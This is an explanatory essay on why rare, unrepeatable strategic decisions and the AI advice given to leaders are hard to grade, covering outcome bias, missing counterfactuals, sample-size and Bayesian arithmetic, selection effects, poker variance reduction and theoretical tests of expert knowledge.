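# Measuring the quality of strategic decisions that are rare and cannot be replayed

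## What makes a rare strategic decision hard to grade

A strategic decision is a high-stakes choice that a leader rarely makes, that is hard to reverse, and whose effects take years to appear. Examples include going to war, closing schools in a pandemic, rescuing a failing bank and rebuilding a pension system. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, describe strategic choices in firms as high-stakes, ambiguous and novel, with feedback that comes late and is noisy because much besides the choice affects the result.

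Voters and historians often grade rare strategic decisions, but they have far less to go on than people who grade work that repeats. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning has 365 results to compare with the forecasts after a year, while a head of government may decide on an invasion once in a career. Leaders have also begun to consult AI systems before making such decisions, and judging whether that advice helps requires being able to tell a better decision from a worse one.

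### Good decisions that end badly

Suppose a government must choose between two plans for freeing hostages. Option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B succeeds 50% of the time. Success is equally valuable under either plan, and failure is equally bad. A is therefore the best choice given what the government knows. Yet A fails 30% of the time, and an observer who sees only the failure can't tell that it was bad luck after a good choice. If the government wrongly picks B, it will still look successful half the time.

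A single result does carry some information. Suppose an observer cannot tell whether the leader picked the stronger or the weaker plan and gives each an even chance. After a success, the chance that the leader picked the stronger plan rises from 50% to about 58% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). After a failure, it drops to 37.5% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5)). Most people would lower their estimate much further after a failed rescue, a habit psychologists call outcome bias.

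The quality of a decision is its merit given what the decision-maker could know at the time, which is separate from the quality of its outcome. The example gives the figures 70% and 50%, but in practice someone has to estimate them, and a large part of deciding well is estimating well. A leader who picked A by tossing a coin would have made the right choice by a bad method, which would probably fail next time.

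### Four obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is the small number of cases. If option A is better than option B, leaders who choose A would get visibly better results over hundreds of hostage crises, but often not over the two or three that one leader might face. The cases also differ, so a record of one war, one banking crisis and one epidemic hardly counts as three tries at the same task.

Noise is a separate problem from the shortage of cases. It is everything other than the choice that affects the result, such as the weather, an ally's change of mind, an opponent's blunder, or the skill of the people who carry out the plan. A single case would show exactly what an option was worth if there were no noise, and the noise would largely average out over many similar cases. But strategic decisions have heavy noise and few similar cases.

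Judgments of a strategic decision also depend on when observers make them. A military operation may look like a triumph in its first week, a mistake after two years and a success again after twenty. Waiting longer only partly helps, because later events and other people's decisions mix with the effects of the original decision. By the time the effects are clear, the leader has often left office.

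The last obstacle is that no one can observe the counterfactual, or what would have happened had the leader chosen differently. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) illustrates the problem with a government as the decision-maker and the opposition as its adviser. When a government's policy goes badly, its defenders can always reply that the alternative would have gone worse, and no observation can confirm or refute them.

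More cases would not remove this obstacle. When the government and the opposition recommend the same course, they share the result, so it gives no reason to prefer either. When they disagree, only the government's option is tried. Suppose a leader overrules an adviser a thousand times and succeeds seven hundred times. An observer learns that the leader's options work about 70% of the time, but the adviser's might have worked 50% of the time or 90%. Babichenko notes that if both sides recommend what they believe is best, the record cannot show whether following the adviser would have left the public better off. Observers often use other benchmarks, such as a similar country or the same country in an earlier period. Babichenko considers these debatable because it is often unclear which country or period is the closest match.

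### Leaders who consult AI systems

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often uses ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion on how to run the country (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an interim study by AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on the social effects of algorithms, describes further cases. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts, often for one or two hours a day. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing.

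AI use is becoming routine among officials below the top level. According to its own briefing, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), Japan's Digital Agency planned a trial of an in-house system called Gennai with about 180,000 officials from May 2026, and it wants senior officials to lead by example. In the United States, OpenAI agreed in August 2025 to give the whole federal workforce access to ChatGPT for a year at a price of one dollar.

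Leaders clearly use these systems, but any use for the gravest strategic decisions is mostly out of public view. New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, a British technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government rejected requests for wider sets of prompts as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch asked for Wildberger's prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister, which is hard to reconcile with one or two hours of use a day.

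One reported case concerns a grave choice. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Time magazine's account of a December 2025 meeting between President Donald Trump and Elon Musk, at which Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the operation, and US forces seized Maduro.

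### The two facts missing from any verdict on AI advice

To judge whether Grok improved Trump's decision, an observer would need to know two counterfactuals: what Trump would have chosen without the chatbot, and what would have followed from that choice.

Measuring Grok's effect on the decision requires knowing what Trump would have chosen without it. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok his question, and may well have been heading towards the operation anyway. No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined it, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). If Trump would have given the same order at the same time and in the same way, Grok had no effect on the decision, however the operation turned out. If he would have held back, the observer still has to work out what Venezuela and the United States would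 look like with Maduro in power.

The value of the help is the value of the assisted decision minus the value of the unassisted one. The hostage example shows how small that difference can be even when the help is excellent. Suppose a leader working alone picks the stronger plan 60% of the time, and an AI adviser raises that to 80%. The adviser halves the leader's rate of wrong choices, but the success rate rises only from 62% to 66%. An observer who counts only rescued hostages must detect a difference of four percentage points.

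A policy's resemblance to a chatbot's answer does not show what officials would have chosen without the chatbot. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs whose figures puzzled economists and other observers, and some of them worked out a formula that reproduced the figures. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch thinks chatbots probably influenced the policy but admits that this cannot be proven. The formula is simple enough that officials could have come up with it themselves.

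Better records would make these decisions somewhat easier to grade. In a letter of October 28, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) told Trump that the questions he and his staff ask chatbots in the course of official duties, and the answers, belong to the United States and must by law be preserved. The letter is partisan and rests on press reports, but such records would at least show what the president asked, what the chatbot answered and when. The exact wording matters because, in small tests by AlgorithmWatch, changing which German politician a briefing was meant for sometimes reversed a chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence best supported. Even a complete transcript would not show what the leader would have done without the conversation. Leaders may not know either, since advice can shape their thinking without their noticing.

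### Outcomes, process and proxies

Evaluators have three broad ways of coping with this difficulty. One is outcome-based evaluation, which means judging a decision or an adviser by what happened afterwards. It appeals because governments exist to produce results. Trump did this with Grok. Officials told Time that after crowds celebrated Maduro's capture, he came away thinking the chatbot was ingenious. But he was judging a single forecast, checked within days, with no other adviser's answer for comparison. He was also crediting Grok with a prediction about crowds, which is much less than advice on whether to seize a head of state.

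Process-based evaluation means judging a decision by how people reached it, given what they could know at the time. The Democrats' letter cites an example from a CNN report. The US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. As forces prepared to intercept the ship, officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. An evaluator examining the process could see that the preparations rested on bad grounds without waiting for a clash with China, while one looking only at outcomes might have found nothing to record.

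It is hard to agree on what a good decision process looks like, and then to see enough of the process to judge it. An interviewer asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant remains in control. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, replied that there is no simple way to monitor for good use, and that it matters more for other people and institutions to hold a person's power to account when that person is more powerful. Bryson also separates the rules for using generative AI well from the rules for making sensitive decisions well. A leader could follow either set and still break the other, for instance by checking every source a chatbot offers but consulting nobody who disagrees.

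Proxy measures are things an evaluator can count and use in place of decision quality. A typical example is Japan's survey of people who use Gennai, the government's generative AI system. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) reports that 6,439 officials responded in August and September 2026. Among those who used the system at least weekly, 71.7% were satisfied. The estimated time saving was about 1.83 hours per person per week. These figures are useful to a manager buying software, but they have almost no bearing on whether ministers decide better, because an official can save nearly two hours a week and still give ministers worse advice.

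Other proxies are closer to the decision. Csaszar and colleagues used investor interest to compare AI-written business plans with entrepreneurs' plans, and many researchers score the accuracy of forecasts. Researchers use proxies because they lack an independent measure of decision quality, but they would need one to check that any proxy tracks decision quality.

### Better by whose standard

Babichenko's model assumes that everyone in a society values results in the same way. This simplification is reasonable for a mathematical argument, but it leaves out much of what people argue about in politics. A "better" decision can mean at least three things: better by the leader's own aims, better for the public, or more accurate about the facts.

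In the Venezuelan case, the grade depends on which of these standards is used. Grok's answer was accurate, since celebrations did follow. If Trump's aim was to remove Maduro, the operation also served that aim. Whether it served the public depends partly on whether the public in question is American or Venezuelan. The House Democrats object that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress, and someone who holds that only Congress may authorise such an attack can call the decision wrong however well Venezuela fares. Kristersson's critics made a related point when they said that voters had elected him and not ChatGPT. Their objection is about who should govern, so better advice would not answer it. An AI system that helps a leader pursue harmful aims more effectively makes decisions worse for the public, even though they improve by the leader's standard.

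Someone has to choose how to gather the facts even when judging accuracy, which is the easiest of the three to measure and looks like the neutral choice. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using language models and found no technical criterion for preferring one of them. Officials have to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight, and their choice affects the evidence a government acts on.

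Agreeing on the facts does not settle what to do either. Two ministers may both accept that option A frees the hostages 70% of the time and option B 50%, and still disagree because one of them thinks a failure under A would be far bloodier. If any success scores 1, a failure under B scores −1 and a failure under A scores −3, then A averages −0.2 and B averages 0, so B is the right choice even though it succeeds less often.

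## How many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck

In the hostage example, excellent advice raised the leader's success rate by only four percentage points, from 62% to 66%. Statisticians have standard methods for calculating how many cases an observer needs to distinguish a difference of a given size from luck. The simplest methods count each decision as a success or failure and assume that one decision has no effect on the next.

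### Planning a comparison

Suppose leaders succeed 50% of the time when they decide alone and 60% of the time when an AI system helps them. A researcher who doesn't know these rates tosses a coin before each decision to choose whether the leader gets help. Over ten assisted and ten unassisted decisions, the researcher should expect about six successes with help and five without. But in about two out of five such comparisons, chance would leave the assisted decisions with no more successes than the unassisted ones.

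A power calculation gives the number of decisions needed to test whether the help makes a difference. The researcher first sets limits on two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, in which the test finds a difference although the help does nothing. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of this. The other is missing a real difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing it. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains that the limits differ because avoiding false alarms is considered more important.

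With those limits, the number of decisions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 follows from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much luck affects a yes-or-no result, and it is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

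For 50% against 60%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the squared gap is 0.01. The formula gives 385 decisions per group, and a slightly different version in *Statistical primer*, another medical guide, gives 388. At ten decisions a year, the researcher would need nearly 80 years. The wait depends heavily on how much the help achieves:

| Success rate without help | Success rate with help | Decisions per group | Years at ten decisions a year |
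|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 | 312 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 77 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 | 7 |
| 62% | 66% | 2,257 | 451 |

One leader makes far fewer than ten strategic decisions a year, so the researcher would have to pool decisions from many governments. The pooled decisions would provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because decisions by the same leader reflect similar habits and circumstances.

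If the researcher stops after ten years, with 50 decisions in each group, the power is only about 17%. The observed gap would have to be nearly 20 points, twice the true gap, to be statistically significant, so any significant effect in a study this small will be exaggerated. A nonsignificant result will be almost as uninformative, because it would usually occur whether or not the help works.

In 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how often these figures would identify a bad surgeon. The typical colon cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and about 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. A surgeon whose patients died at three times that rate had only about a 20% chance of being identified, and raising that chance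 to 90% would take more than 200 operations. Across six kinds of operation, all but one surgeon had a published death rate classed as acceptable. Heads of government have much shorter records than surgeons, and their decisions are much less alike.

A government that only wants to pick an adviser needs fewer cases than a researcher who wants to prove that one is better. After 50 decisions each, the 60% adviser would be ahead of the 50% adviser more than 80% of the time, even though the difference would seldom pass a significance test. If the two cost the same and carry the same risks, choosing whoever is ahead is sensible. In *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, O'Connor similarly thinks it imprudent to choose investment portfolios by significance tests that have little power.

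### What a short record is worth

An observer with only a handful of results can still work out how far they should shift an opinion. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the general rule:

odds after the result = Bayes factor × odds before the result

The Bayes factor is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. For one success in the hostage example, it is 1.4 (0.7 / 0.5), so even odds that the leader had picked the stronger plan became a 58% chance.

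Suppose an adviser is either skilled and right 60% of the time, or guessing and right 50% of the time. Each correct call multiplies the odds of skill by 1.2 (0.6 / 0.5), and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.8 (0.4 / 0.5). Five correct calls out of five multiply the odds by about 2.5 (1.2^5). On Kass and Raftery's scale, a factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention".

With so short a record, the estimate depends heavily on the observer's starting opinion. An observer who began with even odds would now put the chance of skill at 71%, while one who began by thinking only one adviser in ten had this skill would put it at 22%.

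Evidence builds up slowly over a longer record because a good adviser also makes wrong calls. An adviser who is right 60% of the time gets six calls out of ten right on average, and that record gives a factor of only 1.2. At that rate, the factor takes about 150 decisions to reach 20, where Kass and Raftery begin to call evidence strong. That is well below the 770 in the two-group comparison, mainly because this observer assumes the success rate is either 50% or 60%, while the researcher had to estimate both groups' success rates from the data.

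A single outcome can count for much more if one of the hypotheses nearly rules it out. Suppose an adviser is either right 99% of the time or guessing. One wrong call multiplies the odds in favour of the 99% hypothesis by 0.02, which is usually enough to reject it. The same mistake only slightly weakens a claim to be right 60% of the time. Most strategic advice comes without a stated probability, so observers can decide afterwards how much a failure should count.

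### The best of a hundred guessers

An adviser who tosses a coin has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five calls out of five right. Among 100 such advisers, about three will do it, and the chance that at least one will is 96%. A newspaper that looks for someone who called the last five crises correctly will almost certainly find one, even if nobody has any skill.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 advisers guess and ten are right 60% of the time. On average, 2.8 of the guessers and 0.8 of the skilled advisers will have perfect records, so only about 22% of perfect records belong to skilled advisers, as calculated above. Observers overestimate the winner's skill when they forget the other 97 or so advisers.

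In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) calculated the size of this effect for funds whose managers have no skill. He scored each fund by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. Every fund's true score was zero, but the best of five funds scored 1.16 on average, and the best of 30 scored 2.04. The winner's score also varied less in the larger group, which could make the performance look more dependable.

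The same thing happens when an office tries thirty chatbots, or thirty wordings of a prompt, on past crises and keeps the one that did best. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd describe a correction for choosing the best of many investment strategies. An evaluator can make such a correction only by knowing how many candidates were tried, and a company selling the best one has little reason to mention the others.

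Selection also explains regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A perfect record usually comes from both skill and luck, and only the skill carries over to the next decision. In the group of 100, the advisers with perfect records will get only about 52% of their next calls right, because most of them were guessing all along.

Even when skill varies from person to person, an adviser with a very good short record should expect a much lower success rate in future. Suppose advisers' true success rates typically lie within about five percentage points of 50%. Over ten decisions, luck typically moves an adviser's observed success rate about 16 points away from the true rate. Luck then accounts for nearly all the variation between records, so an adviser who gets eight out of ten right should expect a future success rate of about 53%.

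Regression to the mean can easily make AI advice look effective when it isn't. A government may well turn to an AI system after a run of failures. If those failures were partly bad luck, the government's results would probably improve in the following years with any new adviser, or with none. Someone who simply compared results before and after the change would credit the system with the improvement. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the system avoids this error, because regression to the mean then affects the groups with and without it equally on average.

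### Clean records and rare disasters

Some risky policies almost always succeed but occasionally fail disastrously. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates this with Oz, an imaginary fund manager with no investment skill. Oz starts with $100 million and sells bets on an event that has a 10% chance each year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens. Oz keeps all the money in government bonds that yield 4%, and the money is enough to cover about 111 bets.

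In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen, Oz keeps the buyers' money, and the fund earns about 15.5%. In the other one, the buyers collect, leaving the investors about $4.5 million. Averaged over good and bad years, the fund does no better than the bonds. But it has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of avoiding a crash for five years, and its record of about 15.5% a year would then look superb.

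Five clean years are therefore very weak evidence that the fund is safe. A safe fund would certainly survive them, and Oz's fund would survive them 59% of the time, so the Bayes factor in favour of safety is only 1.7. Political risks can be even harder to detect. A policy of military brinkmanship with a 1% risk of a major war each year would get through 20 years without one 82% of the time. Its supporters could cite two decades of peace, but the Bayes factor in favour of a riskless policy would be only 1.2.

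Waiting for better data is rarely practical. Lo calculated that an observer would need 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years to within two percentage points. Harrison and colleagues found the same problem in thyroid surgery, where about 0.08% of patients die in hospital. Even if a surgeon's death rate were five times the average, a whole career would probably include too few operations to give a good chance of detecting it.

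We can avoid this problem by looking at what the decision-maker is doing. Anyone who saw Oz's accounts would find the bets and could work out the danger without waiting for a crash. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, a later paper on the same problem, proves that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. It proposes making managers disclose their positions and strategies. For a government, the equivalent is to examine the risks a policy runs, including those that have not yet led to harm.

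### Results that come in degrees

Many results are more informative than a plain success or failure. An economy grows by some amount, and a fund earns some percentage. Investors have a convenient rule for judging such records:

t-statistic = return-for-risk ratio × √(years observed)

A manager's information ratio is the average yearly margin over a benchmark, divided by the typical year-to-year fluctuation in that margin. The t-statistic measures how far the record is from what luck alone would be expected to produce, and a value of about 2 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms. The t-statistic grows with the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as many years. A manager with a ratio of 1 reaches a t-statistic of 2 in four years, while a manager with a ratio of 0.5 takes sixteen.

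In public policy the ratios may be much lower. Suppose better advice adds half a percentage point to a country's yearly growth, which otherwise fluctuates by about two points around its normal level. This would be a great achievement, since after twenty years the economy would be about 10% larger than without the better advice. But the ratio is only 0.25, so the t-statistic would take 64 years to reach 2.

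People often misread the probabilities this rule gives. Firstlinks, an investment publication, says there is a 17% chance that a manager's ratio of 1 over a single year is just luck. The 17% is actually the chance that a manager with no skill would do at least this well. The chance that this manager has no skill also depends on how common skill is, as with the advisers who made five correct calls. López de Prado and colleagues list this confusion among the standard errors in judging investment records.

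They also warn against assuming that returns follow a normal distribution. Oz's fund shows how misleading that assumption can be. The fund earns the same 15.5% every year until it collapses, so until then its measured fluctuation is zero and its ratio is infinite.

### Getting more from each case

The most direct way to reduce the number of decisions needed is to measure their results more finely. Suppose a decision counts as a success when its result exceeds some threshold on a scale, and help raises the share of successes from 50% to 60%. If the results follow a bell-shaped curve, the average has risen by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A researcher who compares average scores needs about 245 decisions per group, compared with 385 when counting successes. Harrison and colleagues similarly recommend assessing surgeons on outcomes that are more common than death, such as complications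 or how well patients function afterwards. A finer measure helps only if it captures what matters, and people may disagree about what matters in a war or a pension reform.

If one adviser faces an easy crisis and another a hopeless one, their results mostly reflect the difference in difficulty. A paired comparison removes that difference by giving both advisers the same cases and comparing their scores on each one. When the advisers' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across cases, the comparison needs 49 shared cases instead of 245 decisions per group.

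In ordinary bridge, players with strong cards tend to win. Duplicate bridge corrects for this by having the same deal played at several tables and comparing each pair's score with the scores of other pairs who held the same cards. A pair with terrible cards can come first by losing less than the others did. Governments can make similar comparisons by running the same exercise with several teams, but only one team handles a real crisis.

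When a decision cannot be replayed, researchers can sometimes subtract the effect of luck from its result. Poker researchers needed a way to do this because chance influences the game so much. In one match, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes this match and presents a method that gets much more information about skill from each hand.

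An evaluator can correct a result for measurable luck, such as the weather during a hostage rescue. Suppose a plan works 80% of the time on a clear night and 40% of the time in a storm, and three nights in four are clear, so it works 70% of the time overall. If the rescue fails in a storm, its raw score is 0, but the evaluator adds 0.3 because the storm cut the chance of success from 70% to 40%. If it succeeds on a clear night, the evaluator subtracts 0.1 because the good weather raised the chance from 70% to 80%. These corrections average zero over many nights, so they leave the plan's average score at 0.7 while reducing the scatter around it.

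AIVAT makes such a correction for every card the dealer turns over, using a rough estimate of what each position is worth. It also corrects for the random choices the program makes to stay unpredictable, since researchers who have the program know how often it would have bet or folded in each situation. They can also average over the other cards the program might have held while the opponent played the same way. The average result stays correct even when the estimates are poor, but good estimates remove more of the luck.

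In tests on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues used a correction called AIVAT to cut the standard deviation of results by about 68%. The number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by a factor of about ten. Some later versions reduce it further. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, uses one that makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000. The correction can also reverse the apparent result. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) note that the poker program Pluribus lost money overall in a well-known experiment against human players, although AIVAT showed that it played at a superhuman level.

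Much less of the luck in strategic decisions can be subtracted, because poker players know the exact odds of every card but no one knows the odds that an ally will change its mind. Even when the odds are known, correcting for them may not reduce the number of cases needed by much. In the rescue example, correcting for the weather reduces it by only a seventh, because most of the luck comes from other sources. An older poker method that corrects only for the cards needed about two-thirds as many hands as the raw results did, so most of AIVAT's reduction came from knowing how the program plays. An evaluator can learn how an AI adviser tends to decide more easily than a human one, by giving it the same briefing a thousand times and counting how often it recommends each option.

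Evaluators also have to settle the corrections for luck before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment and deliberately chose the estimates of each position's worth after the hands had been played. One choice made all 14 players appear to win enormous amounts, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other choices produced overwhelming statistical evidence that a given player had won, or that the same player had lost. A defence ministry that wants to allow for bad weather when it judges a raid would likewise have to write down beforehand how much a storm lowers the chance of success, because its officials would have every reason to blame the storm if the raid failed.

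## What an observer can learn when the rejected option is never seen

A long enough record would average out luck but might still not show who has the better judgment. Theorists study this problem by imagining an endless record. If an observer still can't identify the better judge from it, more cases won't help.

### Testing forecasters

Forecasts are easier to judge because the observer eventually sees every outcome. Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain each morning, and an inspector wants to know whether the forecaster understands the weather or is bluffing. The inspector might check calibration by seeing whether rain fell on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities should pass whatever check the inspector uses.

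Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass any such test, however the weather turns out. Olszewski (2015) explains in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, a survey of these results, that this person needs to know only which test the inspector will use.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent had to announce the chance of rain first, the forecaster could repeat it and pass. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that the forecaster can do just as well without the announcement by choosing forecasts at random according to a suitable plan. That plan works against any weather, including weather that nobody controls.

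Some tests catch forecasters who are bluffing, but Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that these tests must also use contingent predictions, meaning what the forecaster would expect if certain things happened.

Comparing two forecasters is easier than passing or failing one alone. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison Of Experts*, study tests that identify the better-informed forecaster unless the evidence is indecisive. Their *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes another approach, cross-calibration. For example, an inspector takes the days on which one forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain and the other gave 40%, and counts how often it rained. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, and a bluffer tested alongside that forecaster will nearly always fail.

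These comparisons work because an observer can score both forecasters against the same day's weather. But when two people recommend different actions, the observer sees the result of only one of those actions.

### Honest advice can hide the better judge

In Babichenko's model, a government and an opposition face a long series of choices, and one side knows everything the other knows and something more. The public sees what both sides pick, but only the results of the government's picks, and wants to work out which side knows more.

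Suppose each choice is whether to intervene in a foreign conflict. Staying out is worth 2. An intervention is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so intervening is better whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If both sides honestly back the option they think best, two very different situations can produce the same record:

| Share of cases | What the public sees | Chance of success if the opposition knows more | Chance of success if the government knows more |
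|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Both favour staying out | 0% | 40% |
| One third | Only the opposition favours intervening | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Both favour intervening | 80% | 80% |

Babichenko constructed an example in which the public could not learn from even an endless record whether the government or the opposition knows more. The government intervenes only when both sides favour it, and the public sees 80% of those interventions succeed whichever side knows more. The two situations differ only in cases where the government stayed out. If the opposition knows more, the government misses excellent opportunities when it rejects the opposition's calls to intervene, but if the government knows more, it is right to reject them.

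### A test that works when both sides commit at once

The public can identify the better-informed side if both sides announce their picks simultaneously and care only about winning the test. Babichenko mostly studies scoring tests, which award points in each case and compare averages. In one such test with two options, the government gains points equal to the value of the result when the picks match and loses the same number when they differ. The government therefore tries to match the opposition's pick, while the opposition tries to differ.

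Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and both sides know which is which. The government must be unpredictable, because the opposition would exploit any habit. Nine times as many points are at stake when the government picks the better option, so it picks that option only one time in ten to balance the stakes. Its average score is then zero whatever the opposition recommends, and ties count in the government's favor.

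If only the opposition knows which option is worth 9, the government can no longer balance the stakes. If the government tosses a coin, the opposition recommends the option worth 1, so the government loses 9 points half the time and gains 1 point the other half, an average loss of 4. When each option is equally likely to be the valuable one, the government has no better strategy, and the opposition wins. If only the government knows, it can keep its average at zero and win the tie.

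The public gives up a lot of value for this information. A government that picks the better option one time in ten delivers an average value of 1.8. Always picking the better option would deliver 9, and a coin toss would average 5. The better-informed opposition also wins by deliberately recommending the worse option.

Babichenko proved that a cleverer scoring system cannot remove this loss. With two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee the public more than half of what the government could achieve by doing its best, and tossing a coin already achieves half.

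Suppose a safe option is worth 100, and a gamble is worth a million if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The government should always gamble if the chance of success is 1%, because the gamble is then worth about 10,000 on average, and never if the chance is zero. But under any scoring test that identifies the better side, the government has to choose at random, and how often it gambles can't fall sharply as the chance drops from 1% to zero. If it gambles more than half the time at 1%, it still gambles about half the time or more when success is impossible.

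The public can avoid most of the harm by applying the test only to the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th cases and so on, and rewarding good results in the rest. As the gaps grow, the harm becomes negligible, and the test still almost certainly identifies the better side. But only ten of the first hundred decisions would be tested, and few governments make a hundred strategic decisions. No public would accept a government that chose the worse war plan in the tested cases to prove its competence.

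### When one side answers the other

An opposition usually responds to what the government has already decided. Babichenko proved that when one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test can identify the better-informed side in every situation.

A workable scoring test has to average zero when both sides know the same things. Babichenko shows that the side moving second can then keep its average score at zero without knowing anything. A tie therefore can't count as a win for that side, because it could then win while knowing nothing. If a tie counts as a win for the side moving first, the test has to deduct points from that side whenever it picks the worse option. This requires comparing the results of both options, but the public sees only the result of the one chosen.

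It is easier to tell who is better informed when one option is safe and has a known value. Suppose an adviser makes a recommendation on each proposed intervention before the government decides. The government scores nothing if it stays out. If it intervenes, it gains a point when the result shows the adviser was wrong and loses a point when the adviser was right. A better-informed adviser recommends the better option each time, so the government can't score above zero on average, and a tie counts as a win for the adviser. A better-informed government can win by intervening only when it knows the advice is wrong, which includes launching interventions it expects to fail just to prove the adviser wrong for recommending them.

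If the government moves first, no scoring test works even here. The opposition may know that a rejected intervention would have succeeded, but it can't prove this, and an ignorant opposition can make the same claim. Babichenko uses this kind of imitation to show that, with this order of moves, no well-behaved test of any type can both identify the better side and leave the government free to make the best decisions.

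When a leader asks an AI system for advice before deciding, an observer could in principle learn from the record which of them knows more. This is possible when the leader accepts or rejects a proposal, but not when the leader chooses between several uncertain options. The leader could instead commit to a decision before reading the AI's answer, as some trials require, but then the answer can't improve that decision.

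An AI system can be useful without knowing more than the leader. In the model, one side knows everything the other does, but a real AI system may know much less than a president's staff and still supply one important fact they have missed.

Babichenko finds that the public could learn much more if both sides also forecast the result of the option the government takes. The side whose forecasts had the smaller average squared error would be better informed. An adviser who doesn't yet know the government's choice would give a forecast for each option. Babichenko remarks that astute politicians often prefer to discuss the consequences of untried options. The public could also let the two sides take turns in office and compare their results. Elections roughly do this, though successive governments face different circumstances.

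### Paying for accurate advice

A leader might pay for accuracy to get honest forecasts, but acting on those forecasts determines which option goes ahead, and therefore which forecasts anyone can check. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on what will happen under each option. The leader can then choose the option with the best predicted outcome, and the market cancels the bets on the others.

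*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) shows how an expert could profit by lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting the estimate for A. If the expert instead pushes the market's estimate for B below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid for the correction.

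Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reliably reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen and the market pays more for forecasts about unlikely choices. If the manager hires the less favoured developer 5% of the time, the market multiplies payments for forecasts about that developer by 20. As the chance approaches zero, the manager's possible losses grow without limit. A government using such a market would have to be willing to start a war it thought unwise if a random draw selected that option.

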